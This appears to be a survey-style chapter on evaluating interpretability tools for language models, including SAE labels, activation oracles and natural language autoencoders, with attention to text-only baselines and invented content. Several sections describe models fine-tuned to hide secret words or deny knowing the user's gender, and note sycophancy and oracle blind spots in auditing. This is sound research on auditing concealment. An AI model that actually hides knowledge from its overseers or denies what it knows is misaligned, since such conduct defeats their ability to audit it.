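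A simpler baseline is to label random directions in activation space instead of SAE features. Cunningham and colleagues did this for Pythia-70M, and also labeled the directions found by two standard statistical methods. SAE features scored much higher in the early layers but had almost no advantage by the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that the text that activates later features may be a poor basis for labeling them, since those features are often better explained by their effect on the output.

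Random dictionaries can also calibrate other metrics. Researchers often train an SAE twice from different random starts and check whether both runs find the same vectors. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) reports that, with limited computing power, the similarity between such runs can be within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries, even when reconstruction seems to have stopped improving.

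### Subtracting the word itself

None of these comparisons separates a feature's response to context from its response to the current word. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) tried to separate the two during training. They estimate that in a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, 35% to 45% of features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They attribute this to the training data, in which common words and phrases appear millions of times more often than most other combinations.

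Their remedy is a lookup table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The reconstruction of activation h at token t becomes

reconstruction = D f(h) + b + L(t)

Here f(h) contains the feature activations, D contains the feature vectors, b is a constant, and L(t) is the table's entry for the token t. The entry starts as the activation the model computes for that token without context, and training then adjusts it. Because the table supplies the part of the activation that the token alone predicts, the features can represent the rest.

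On layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, these SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 features per SAE, without knowing which SAE each came from, on a scale from 1 for single words to 5 for deep meaning. For one type of SAE, the average rating was 1.7 without the table and 3.0 with it, though they call the ratings preliminary.

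The table can subtract both too little and too much. It covers only the current token, so a feature for the phrase "New York" may remain even though the phrase appears in the input. The table can also include knowledge that came from the weights. If a model has learned to connect the name Alice with Peru in every context, the entry for "Alice" can include that connection, and the features need not represent it. An auditor looking for facts the model has learned should therefore inspect the table as well.

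Researchers can use token entropy and word lists to test an existing SAE. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that seem to detect reasoning because they are much more active on worked solutions than on other text. For each feature, they ranked tokens by the average activation each token produced, then inserted a few of the top ones into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, these insertions alone activated between 45% and 90% of the features.

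They judged each feature by the most effective of several insertion methods, which raises these percentages somewhat. They then used a language model to look for counterexamples to the remaining features, including paraphrases that kept the reasoning but no longer activated the feature. No feature met their criteria for tracking reasoning itself.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the pressure to use few features favors simple cues. In their simplified model, an activation combines one fixed cue, such as the word "wait", with reasoning that varies from text to text across many directions. The SAE's penalty λ on feature use sets every coordinate smaller than λ/2 to zero and shrinks the others by λ/2. For illustration, suppose the cue has size 1 and the reasoning has the same total size spread over 100 directions, or about 0.1 in each. With λ = 0.4, the cue keeps a value of 0.8, while about 95%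 of the reasoning coordinates become zero. The model is too simple to prove that real SAEs behave this way, but it shows how they could favor a word over the reasoning that accompanies it.

The share of single-token features also depends on the type of SAE. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026), which examines 3.5 million features in five models, finds that such features are concentrated in the first layer. In that layer, they were about 46 times as common in one public collection of SAEs as in another at a comparable scale. Comparisons between trained and random networks should therefore use the same type of SAE for both.

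### A feature labeled "legal language"

Suppose a feature has the label "legal language", and a researcher wants to know how much of the label's score comes from a few obvious words. The numbers in this example are invented.

She ranks tokens by average activation, as Ma and colleagues did, and keeps the top ten, including "plaintiff", "statute" and "court". She does this on separate text, so that the list isn't fitted to the test passages. The test set contains 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that don't. A language model uses the label to predict which are which:

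| Passages | Number | Predicted active from the label |
|---|---|---|
| Active, with a listed word | 80 | 78 |
| Active, without a listed word | 20 | 10 |
| Inactive, with a listed word | 12 | 10 |
| Inactive, without a listed word | 88 | 2 |

The label is right for 78 + 10 + 2 + 86 = 176 passages, or 88%. Predicting "active" whenever a listed word appears is right for 80 + 88 = 168 passages, or 84%, so the label scores only 4 percentage points higher than the word list.

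Conditional V-information gives a better measure of what the label adds. Let A be whether the feature is active, W whether the passage contains a listed word, and L the prediction made from the label. Using the frequencies in the table as probabilities:

H(A) = 1 bit

H(A) − H(A | L) = 1 − 0.529 = 0.471 bits

H(A | W) − H(A | W, L) = 0.630 − 0.515 = 0.115 bits

The label provides 0.471 bits by itself but 0.115 bits beyond the word list, so the list accounts for about three quarters of the label's apparent value. Nearly all of the remainder comes from passages without listed words, which might include a landlord's letter about a deposit. Among these, the label identifies 10 of the 20 active passages and raises only 2 false alarms. The label barely helps in passages with a listed word, because the predictor also classifies most of the inactive ones as legal, perhaps including one about a tennis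 court.

The 0.115 bits are evidence that the feature responds to more than the ten listed words. A longer list or a text classifier might reduce this figure further, and an SAE trained on a random version of the network would show how much of it requires learned weights. Even if the figure holds up after both checks, it measures only how well the label predicts the feature, and a person reading the landlord's letter can already tell that it concerns a legal matter. The feature would add information for that reader only if it helped predict something the reader can't tell from the letter, such as whether the model will refuse to give legal advice.

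## Checking question-answering verbalizers against the text alone

A researcher can check an SAE label against the passages that activate the feature. A verbalizer's answer is harder to check, because it may come from the target model, the input or the verbalizer's own knowledge. Li and colleagues ran three tests to distinguish these sources.

### How a second model reads an activation

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, need no training. A researcher might run the target model on "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin" and copy the activation at the last token. She then gives a second model the prompt "The official currency of x", replaces its activation at the x with the copied one, and lets it continue the sentence. If the models come from different families, she must first fit a mapping between their activations. Li and colleagues used Patchscopes by inserting the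 activation at each layer of the second model, one layer at a time. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so this produced 32 answers to each question, and they counted the method as correct if any of the answers was right.

Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the second model on LatentQA, a set of questions and answers about activations. Most are about the instructions a model has received, such as to talk like a pirate. LIT inserts one layer's activations for all the input tokens into the second model, which produces one answer.

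Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this approach. They trained their oracles on about a million examples: 64,000 from LatentQA, 336,000 yes-or-no questions about texts, and 600,000 exercises in predicting the words before or after an activation. The oracle's prompt contains one placeholder token per activation. If hᵢ is the oracle's own vector at a placeholder after its second layer, and vᵢ is the activation from the target model, the new vector is

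hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

The formula rescales the activation to the length of the vector already there, so activations from any layer have the same strength after rescaling. An oracle can take a single activation or a long sequence of them as input.

### Six tasks that a reader of the text can solve

Earlier studies evaluated Patchscopes and LIT on factual questions about something the input mentions. Li and colleagues repeated six of these tasks with Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, using the same model as target and verbalizer. Their text-only baseline was the same type of model without verbalizer training. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens. The table shows the share of correct answers.

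| Task | Llama: LIT | Llama: Patchscopes | Llama: text | Ministral: LIT | Ministral: Patchscopes | Ministral: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
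| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The text-only reader matched or beat both verbalizers on average. These averages give the 36 questions about food as much weight as the 1,344 about athletes' positions. If every question counts equally, LIT leads for Llama, 0.71 to 0.66, and the text-only reader leads for Ministral, 0.69 to 0.66.

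LIT's lead for Llama comes from the two athlete tasks, where it is statistically significant. LIT could have this lead without using anything the target model computed, because it has learned to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model may reach the 20-token limit before giving the answer.

The similar averages don't show that LIT ignored the activations, either. Both the target and the verbalizer have learned that New Zealand uses the dollar, so the answer "dollar" could come from information in either model. The tasks don't distinguish these two sources, so they can't show that a verbalizer reveals what the target has learned.

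The scores also depend on details unrelated to the target's knowledge. When Li and colleagues reran Patchscopes on Llama one job at a time instead of in parallel, its average rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Question wording matters too. When a question about the New Zealand coin added that the currency "must be" the shekel, LIT answered that it was.

### Answering from rebuilt text

Text inversion would let a verbalizer answer such questions using only the input and its own knowledge. To test whether the activations preserve enough of the text for this, Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama to reproduce passages from their layer 15 activations. They used this copy to rebuild the input text for the six tasks, then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama that saw no activations.

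Text rebuilt from the activations of every token nearly matched the original, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording. Given this text, the ordinary Llama averaged 0.64 on the six tasks, the same as LIT and as the ordinary Llama given the original text.

A single activation preserved much less. Given only the last token's activation, the best inverter reconstructed "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", and its BLEU score was 13. Answers based on such text were right about 30% of the time. Patchscopes was right 38% of the time when it gave 32 answers per question, but only about 10% of the time when it read the same layer and gave one answer.

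Li and colleagues' figures contain exceptions to their claim that rebuilt text always beats verbalization when both use the same layer. Reading layer 15, LIT scored 0.68 on athletes' positions and 0.83 on their sports, while the ordinary Llama scored 0.58 and 0.76 from the rebuilt text. Text inversion could therefore account for most of LIT's performance on these tasks, but the experiment doesn't show that LIT works this way.

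### Questions about invented people

To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, a researcher could use a verbalizer from another model family. But LIT's scores on the six tasks fell to between 0.00 and 0.20 when Ministral verbalized Llama's activations. Li and colleagues instead kept both models in the same family and trained the target model on facts that the verbalizer hadn't learned.

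Their dataset, PersonaQA, describes 72 invented people, each with a country and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Li and colleagues had language models write 500 biographies and interviews per person and fine-tuned the target on them. They then ran the target on a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and had the verbalizer complete "The country of origin for x". The dataset has three versions:

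- In the original, the facts fit common associations with the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- PersonaQA-Shuffled keeps the names but reassigns the facts, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- PersonaQA-Fantasy invents everything. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes Zephyrball.

For Llama, the accuracies on country were:

| Version | Text alone | Patchscopes | LIT |
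|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the original version, LIT was right twice as often as the text-only reader, but that alone doesn't show that LIT read the target's knowledge. The gap was even wider with Ministral, where LIT got every country right and the text-only reader got only 3% right. However, that reader mostly refused to answer or exceeded the 20-token limit, and LIT's accuracy with Ministral fell to 1% after shuffling. A verbalizer can therefore look good merely because the text-only baseline answered in the wrong format.

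Li and colleagues also compared LIT's answers about the people whose facts had been shuffled with the original facts. For Llama, 94% of the countries LIT gave matched the original facts, which this target had never learned. For example, if the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from France, LIT would usually still answer "Pakistan". These answers most likely come from the verbalizer's own associations with the name. But the target was also trained on such names before fine-tuning, so its activations may still contain an association with Pakistan.

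After shuffling, Patchscopes still had an accuracy of 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games. To check whether its many attempts could explain this, Li and colleagues had an ordinary Llama answer each question 32 times from the text, and counted a question as correct if any of the answers was right. Llama scored 0.19 on both topics.

They then reversed the roles, training the verbalizer but not the target on a larger fantasy dataset of invented facts about 200 people. A verbalizer that reported only the target's knowledge should have scored zero, but LIT averaged 0.27 across the six attributes and Patchscopes averaged 0.37. The target's activations could supply the name, and the verbalizer could add what it had learned about that person. Some of the correct answers may also have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and the verbalizer had seen them in training.

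### What a score of zero means

A score of zero on the fantasy version could mean that the verbalizer failed to read a fact or that the activations didn't contain it. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target had learned the facts. Given a prompt such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", it produced the right country 86% of the time and the right board game 50% of the time.

That shows the facts were in the weights, but the verbalizers read activations from "My name is Gravos Brixuna", a sentence the target can process without recalling a country. If the target retrieves the country only when the text requires it, the activations may contain little more than the name, and even a perfect verbalizer could report little else.

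Linear probes could help decide between these explanations. Li and colleagues trained probes on the last token's activation at layer 15, using 160 of the 200 people in the larger dataset and testing on the other 40. Accuracy ranged from 0.18 for country to 0.38 for food, and averaged 0.25. A verbalizer trained on the fantasy facts averaged 0.24 with LIT on people it hadn't seen.

Li and colleagues take the probe results as a sign that the activations contain some of the facts, but the evidence is weak. Random guessing would be right at least 10% of the time, and always choosing the most common answer could do better. With 40 test people, an accuracy of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.07. The target could recall only 20% of the countries in this dataset, so we can infer little about either the probe or the verbalizer from a low score on country.

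The low scores don't prove that the facts are absent, either. Each probe had to learn weights for 4,096 numbers from 160 people, and the facts may be easier to find in another layer or at another token. The probes also used a different dataset from the one on which LIT and Patchscopes scored zero.

The choice of tokens could explain some failures. Patchscopes reads only the last token, so it misses anything stored earlier in the name. Karvonen and colleagues compared reading the last token with reading the full sequence on four tests, including their own version of PersonaQA. Oracles did better with the full sequence on every test except one about secret words. LIT already reads every token, so its zero can't come from missing part of the name, but it could still come from stopping before the target needs to retrieve the country.

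In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave the target the shuffled facts about a person, followed by "Their name is", so it had to retrieve a name that wasn't in the prompt. They read its activations with a verbalizer trained on the unshuffled facts. When reading the last layers, the verbalizer produced part of the correct name in up to 14% of cases, but never the full name. The researchers attribute these partial matches to the target being about to output the first name. This fits the idea that a verbalizer can report a learned fact once the target starts to use it.

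The fantasy version is also unusually hard because the verbalizer has to produce "Veloria", a word it has never seen, from a vector whose meaning the target learned during fine-tuning. The shuffled version, the only one Karvonen and colleagues used, avoids this problem because its answers are ordinary words.

They built their own dataset of 100 people and gave the oracles the full sequence of activations. Open models without oracle training answered correctly about 5% of the time, and trained oracles about 14%. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Names no longer predict the facts in this version, so the gains suggest the oracles read some of what the targets had learned. Training might also have made them better at guessing common answers. Asking the same questions without activations would test this.

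### Secret words that the text doesn't reveal

A cleaner test uses the taboo models, 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B that Cywiński and colleagues trained to hint at secret words. Karvonen and colleagues gave these models prompts such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", collected the activations over the prompt, and asked an oracle for the secret word. They had trained the oracle only on activations from the original Gemma.

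The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The prompts are the same for every copy, so the text can't explain this result. Even with a list of all 20 words, someone who saw only the prompt would be right 5% of the time on average. Reading only the token that opens the assistant's turn raised accuracy above 21%.

In another test, the target had learned to treat its user as one specific gender, male or female, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The oracle identified the assumed gender 97% of the time.

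A third test is weaker evidence of added information. The prompt contained an instruction hidden in base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used internals, but a text-only reader with a decoder could recover it every time. Anthropic also notes that prompting the target worked better than the oracle on this task.

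Karvonen and colleagues also tried subtracting the text's contribution directly. They gave a model the same request, for a joke about a barista and a physicist, before and after fine-tuning it on data containing bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They then gave the oracle the difference between the activations. An auditing agent that used the oracle's descriptions typically identified the subject of the fine-tuning. Since the prompt was the same in both runs, a description of the joke couldn't have revealed that subject.

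These results show that oracles can add information about a model's weights, but not how often they would do so for a model that hasn't been trained to keep a secret. General chat made up 90% of the taboo models' fine-tuning data, which should make a constant, easily readable trace of the secret word less likely. But the test prompts were direct requests for the word, unlike "My name is Mohammad Aziz", which contains no request for his country. This may have made the word easier to find in the activations.

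### Same words, different contexts

In *current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues tested the published oracles on ordinary Qwen3 models. One test kept the words the same and changed the text before them. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, with one version in each pair missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They then inserted the same neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", into the target model's reasoning on both versions.

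The oracle read only the activations over the fragment and had to judge whether information was missing. It gave the same judgment for both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. Jakkli and colleagues suspect it relied on surface cues. They didn't run a probe to check whether the activations over those few words contained the difference. So, as with the zero on PersonaQA-Fantasy, the activations may have lacked the information, or the oracle may have failed to read it.

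A second experiment concerned backtracking, where a model stops and reconsiders. The oracle gave a correct and specific reason in about 10% of 2,300 such cases. The share fell to about 5% after Jakkli and colleagues removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text.

They also edited the earlier reasoning to change why the target model backtracked, while leaving the words whose activations the oracle read unchanged. In one case, the target originally checked 17 × 23 with an algebraic identity, and in the edited version it checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed to match, as it did in 8 of the 15 edited cases. In all 8, the answer repeated a keyword from just before the words the oracle was reading from. The oracle saw none of the text, so it must have got the keyword from the activations, but anyone with the transcript could have found the keyword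 in the text.

The oracle's own knowledge can also make results misleading. Jakkli and colleagues asked about topics that Qwen3 censors, such as the 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square. On some of these topics, the oracle revealed more without activations than with them. They suggest that oracle training had partly undone the censorship. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the conference version of this work, recommends that every evaluation include a run without activations and tasks that text inversion can't solve.

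Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, responded with a set of 11 tests called AObench and a new way to train oracles. One test gives the oracle the same words from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. To discourage text inversion in training, they had a language model split the target's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. Together with other changes, this raised the average AObench score from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 means chance.

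The test with different contexts can catch an oracle that only restates the words it was given. It can't fully rule out text inversion, because an activation also carries information about earlier text. An oracle would pass if it reported that one passage comes from a problem about a swimming pool and the other from a problem about a train, which anyone with both transcripts can see. Passing shows that the oracle uses the activations, but not that it reports anything beyond the full input.

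Bauer and colleagues also dispute part of the critique. On their sycophancy test, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, but its AUROC was 0.83. The oracle tended to answer "no", but it assigned a higher probability to "yes" when the model was being sycophantic, which is a good reason to use the probabilities. This bias toward "no" may not explain Jakkli and colleagues' result, because they reported a low AUROC too, only 0.60. It still could if they calculated that figure from the oracle's yes-or-no answers.

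The number of activations also affects the score. On a backtracking task with Qwen3-8B, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. With 50, it beat an ordinary Qwen3-8B that read the full text.

That comparison favors the oracle in one respect, since only the oracle had special training. Bauer and colleagues also trained a model toward the same objective but gave it all the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison early in the project and don't consider it strong evidence. Still, this control best isolates what activations add, and any claim of an advantage over the text needs it. A text-only model couldn't match the oracle on the taboo task, because the text doesn't distinguish the copies.

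Oracles also give wrong answers confidently, and asking repeatedly can help. On a taboo task, single answers were right 47% of the time. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This discarded about four in five cases, but 94% of the remaining answers were right. Checking for agreement wouldn't catch an oracle that consistently answers from its own associations, as LIT did with the shuffled countries.

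### Blind spots for particular concepts

An oracle can also fail to report a concept that the activations clearly contain. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, each to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They trained one oracle on activations from the original model and others on activations from the copies.

Oracles trained on the fine-tuned copies did worse than the oracle from the original model. For copies trained only on the word game and willing to give hints, the original model's oracle named the secret 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret only 35%. The weakness was specific to the word the oracle's training copy had hidden. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the leaf-trained oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to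 "moon", and the moon-trained oracle did the reverse.

Some of the 94% may come from clues in the text, because one of the five conditions had the copies give hints. But recovery was also strong when the copies wrote uninformative text, so clues can't explain all of the 94%. The difference between oracles is harder to attribute to the text, since all of them read the same models.

The oracles with blind spots hadn't lost the information. Linear probes could still identify the secret from the oracles' own internal vectors, with accuracy well above the 20% expected by chance. Removing the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23 of an oracle also raised the probability of the hidden word. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that training had changed how the oracle turns the concept into an answer. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present in almost all the training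 activations but was never the answer to a training question.

An auditor who retrains an oracle on a suspicious model's activations, hoping to read the model better, may therefore hide the concept she is looking for. Testing the oracle on another model with a known secret wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, because the leaf-trained oracle can still find "moon". She should also question the suspicious model with an oracle trained on the original model, before any fine-tuning.

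## Checking natural language autoencoders for restated and invented content

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) receives an activation but no question, so an auditor's wording can't steer it toward an expected answer. However, its training can give a high reward to a description that repeats the input, or to one full of invented details if it helps rebuild the activation.

### How training scores a description

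The two halves of an NLA, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer reads a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's starting vector, then writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the paragraphs and outputs a vector.

Unmodified copies can't do this, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with a supervised stage. Claude Opus 4.5 read the beginnings of documents and listed the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to write these lists from activations, and the reconstructor to predict activations from the lists. Claude had seen only the text, so at this stage the verbalizer learned to write what a capable reader can work out from the input.

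Reinforcement learning follows, and each step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of activations from the target model and rescale each to length 1.
2. Sample descriptions of them from the verbalizer.
3. Reward the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor comes close to the original activation.
4. Train the reconstructor on the same descriptions, with the original activations as the correct answers.

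A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the supervised stage. When the researchers skipped that stage in early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). Let h be an activation, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the average activation:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

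A perfect reconstructor scores 1, and one that always outputs the average activation scores 0. A reconstructor that does worse than this baseline scores below 0. The supervised stage typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### Why copying the input earns reward

The verbalizer could earn a high reward by quoting the text that led up to the activation. The reconstructor started with the same layers that computed the activation, so it could process the quoted text in much the same way and get close to the original activation. An auditor who already had the transcript would learn nothing from the quote.

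Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations sometimes quote whole sentences from the context. An explanation cannot copy the whole context, because it has fewer than 500 tokens and the training contexts are longer. The researchers suggest that with so little space, describing the model's processing may help reconstruction more than quoting does.

The length limit is a weak safeguard, though, because the last few words before an activation already predict much of it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA whose verbalizer read the activations at 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8, so a short quotation could have achieved most of its score. Its explanations repeated 11.2 consecutive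 tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. Bazzani and Mossing don't consider this a major problem yet, because the NLA did about as well as the ordinary one on most of their other tests.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tracked their NLAs during training with five tests. These don't rule out restatement either, since a reader of the full input would probably do well on all of them. On one test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

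### When an average beats the NLA

The FVE depends on how varied the activations are, as well as on the NLA's error. Suppose activations from varied web pages have an average squared distance of 0.8 from their mean, and the NLA's average squared error is 0.2. The FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75, which suggests that the explanations preserve most of each activation. Now suppose an auditor looks at versions of one math problem, whose activations have an average squared distance of only 0.05 from their mean. If the NLA's error stays at 0.2, the FVE falls to 1 − 0.2/0.05 = −3.

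Researchers found a similar result when they tested the public NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 900 competition math problems. The target models had to answer immediately, so any reasoning had to happen inside the network, and the verbalizers read the last activation before the answer. For Qwen, the average activation across all the problems was a better estimate of the real activation than the NLA's reconstruction. For versions of one problem that differed only in the price of a can of soup, the average across those versions was a better estimate than the reconstructions from all three NLAs. Gemma's NLA still picked up some of the differences between versions, but its errors were larger than the effect of changing the price.

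The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent explanations in the style of real ones, using only the problem statement. A single invented explanation usually reconstructed the activation less well than a real one, but the best of ten matched it. Although picking the best of ten favors the invented explanations, a reconstruction score at this level doesn't rule out that a real explanation is also a good guess from the problem.

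The contents of the explanations supported the same conclusion. On the 123 easiest problems, only 16% of the explanations before Gemma's correct answers resembled a chain of reasoning. In one of the most convincing cases, an explanation mentioned a special class of numbers that accounted for Gemma's wrong answer, but Claude Opus easily guessed the same mistake without the explanation. Bazzani and Mossing ran a related test on Qwen3-8B, in which an explanation passes if it mentions a plausible way of solving the problem. A verbalizer that recovers the problem statement could pass this test without describing what the model did.

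### Why reconstruction can't certify meaning

Denamganaï proves that reconstruction scores can't detect certain errors at all. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "trademark" and "copyright" everywhere, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. Write AV for the verbalizer, AR for the reconstructor and σ for the swap:

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h))

The reconstruction and every score based on it stay the same, but an auditor who reads the explanation now believes that a conversation about trademarks is about copyright. The same argument works for any consistent relabeling, so no reconstruction score, however high, guarantees that a reader will understand the text correctly.

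Existing NLAs don't seem to rely much on such private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the paragraphs of explanations, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. But explanations in ordinary language can still be false. Denamganaï points to an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who trained an NLA on implausible descriptions in its supervised stage. Its final FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA.

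Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation while giving a wrong account of what the activation does. The reconstructor needs only the identifying information.

Training can also fail to reward true and useful information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trace this to the fact that the reconstructor must output a single vector. Let μ be the mean of all the activations that fit a description. Since activations and reconstructions both have length 1, the lowest possible average error is

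2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right cancel out, so μ is zero. The lowest possible error is therefore 2, the same as with no description, and the verbalizer gets no extra reward for the information.

Lek and colleagues therefore built Flow-NLA, whose reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise. Ruling out "up" and "down" now reduces the error. In tests on three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, and invented content grew more slowly than under ordinary training.

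### How much the explanations invent

To measure confabulation, Lek and colleagues split explanations into individual claims and had a language model check each claim against the source text. They gave a second judge only the explanation, and the judge had to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates. The table shows results, in percent, for four public NLAs.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation they occupy | True continuation picked |
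|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 74.8 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1 | 67.5 | 96.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3 | 55.4 | 98.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4 | 56.9 | 99.0 |

An explanation can be mostly wrong and still identify its source. One text gives the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicates that someone's real name is about to appear, but gives "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". That is enough to pick the right continuation out of ten, even though both names are wrong.

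The first column can count true claims as unsupported along with invented ones. For example, the source text wouldn't support a correct report that the model planned to refuse. A score based on the text therefore can't distinguish the insights an auditor wants from fabrications, and an NLA that only paraphrased its input would get a perfect score.

Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs for three models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs, the rate of false claims about the context stayed roughly flat. Neither result suggests that more training of this kind will fix the problem.

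Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust an explanation's claims about themes more than its names or quotations. For a text about Korean history, an explanation might correctly identify the Joseon dynasty but cite a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims that recur at several neighboring tokens are also more likely to be true. However, the researchers tested recurrence only on claims about the text, and neighboring activations share almost all of their input, so recurrence may mainly identify accurate restatements.

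Direct supervision reduces false claims but can make explanations vague. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that a judge could verify. When they applied it throughout training, the NLA described a blog's list of music genres as a "music listing involving release or artist context". Applying the reward only for the last 50 steps improved accuracy with much less vagueness. Their judge checked claims against the text and its likely continuations, and ignored claims about the model's inner state. The method therefore makes restatements more trustworthy but doesn't directly encourage the NLA to add anything.

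### Picking the true account from a lineup

An auditor may not need every claim to be right if the explanation as a whole helps her tell true accounts from false ones. Denamganaï tested this on logs of people's conversations with ChatGPT, using 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma 3 12B. Each model processed the logged text, and its NLA explained the resulting activations. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts, each covering one aspect, such as what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims to something absent from the conversation. Each true account and its false versions formed a lineup. A different language model judged the lineup using either the transcript or the NLA's explanation of one activation near the end, and picked the account that fitted best.

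The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats, with half credit for ties, so random guessing scores 0.5. But a judge may do better than that without any evidence, for instance because the rivals resemble one another and the true account stands out. Denamganaï therefore ran each judge again on the same lineups with evidence from a different conversation. The result is the shuffled-evidence floor, and the gain is the share of the remaining distance that the right evidence covers:

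gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

Qwen's explanations scored 0.615, against a floor of 0.563. That is a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12%. More than half of the improvement over guessing came from the lineup itself, so comparing the score only with guessing would overstate what the explanations add.

Denamganaï also replaced each true account with a paraphrase, in case the judge was only matching wording. The results for Qwen were:

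| Judge's evidence | True account | Score | Floor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Original wording | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |
| Transcript | Paraphrased | 0.965 | 0.575 | 91.8% |
| Explanation | Original wording | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% |
| Explanation | Paraphrased | 0.591 | 0.533 | 12.5% |

Gemma's explanations gave a gain of about 25% with either wording. In principle, the transcript had to give a larger gain, because it determines every fact in these lineups. The size of the gap is more useful because it shows how little of the detail the explanations include.

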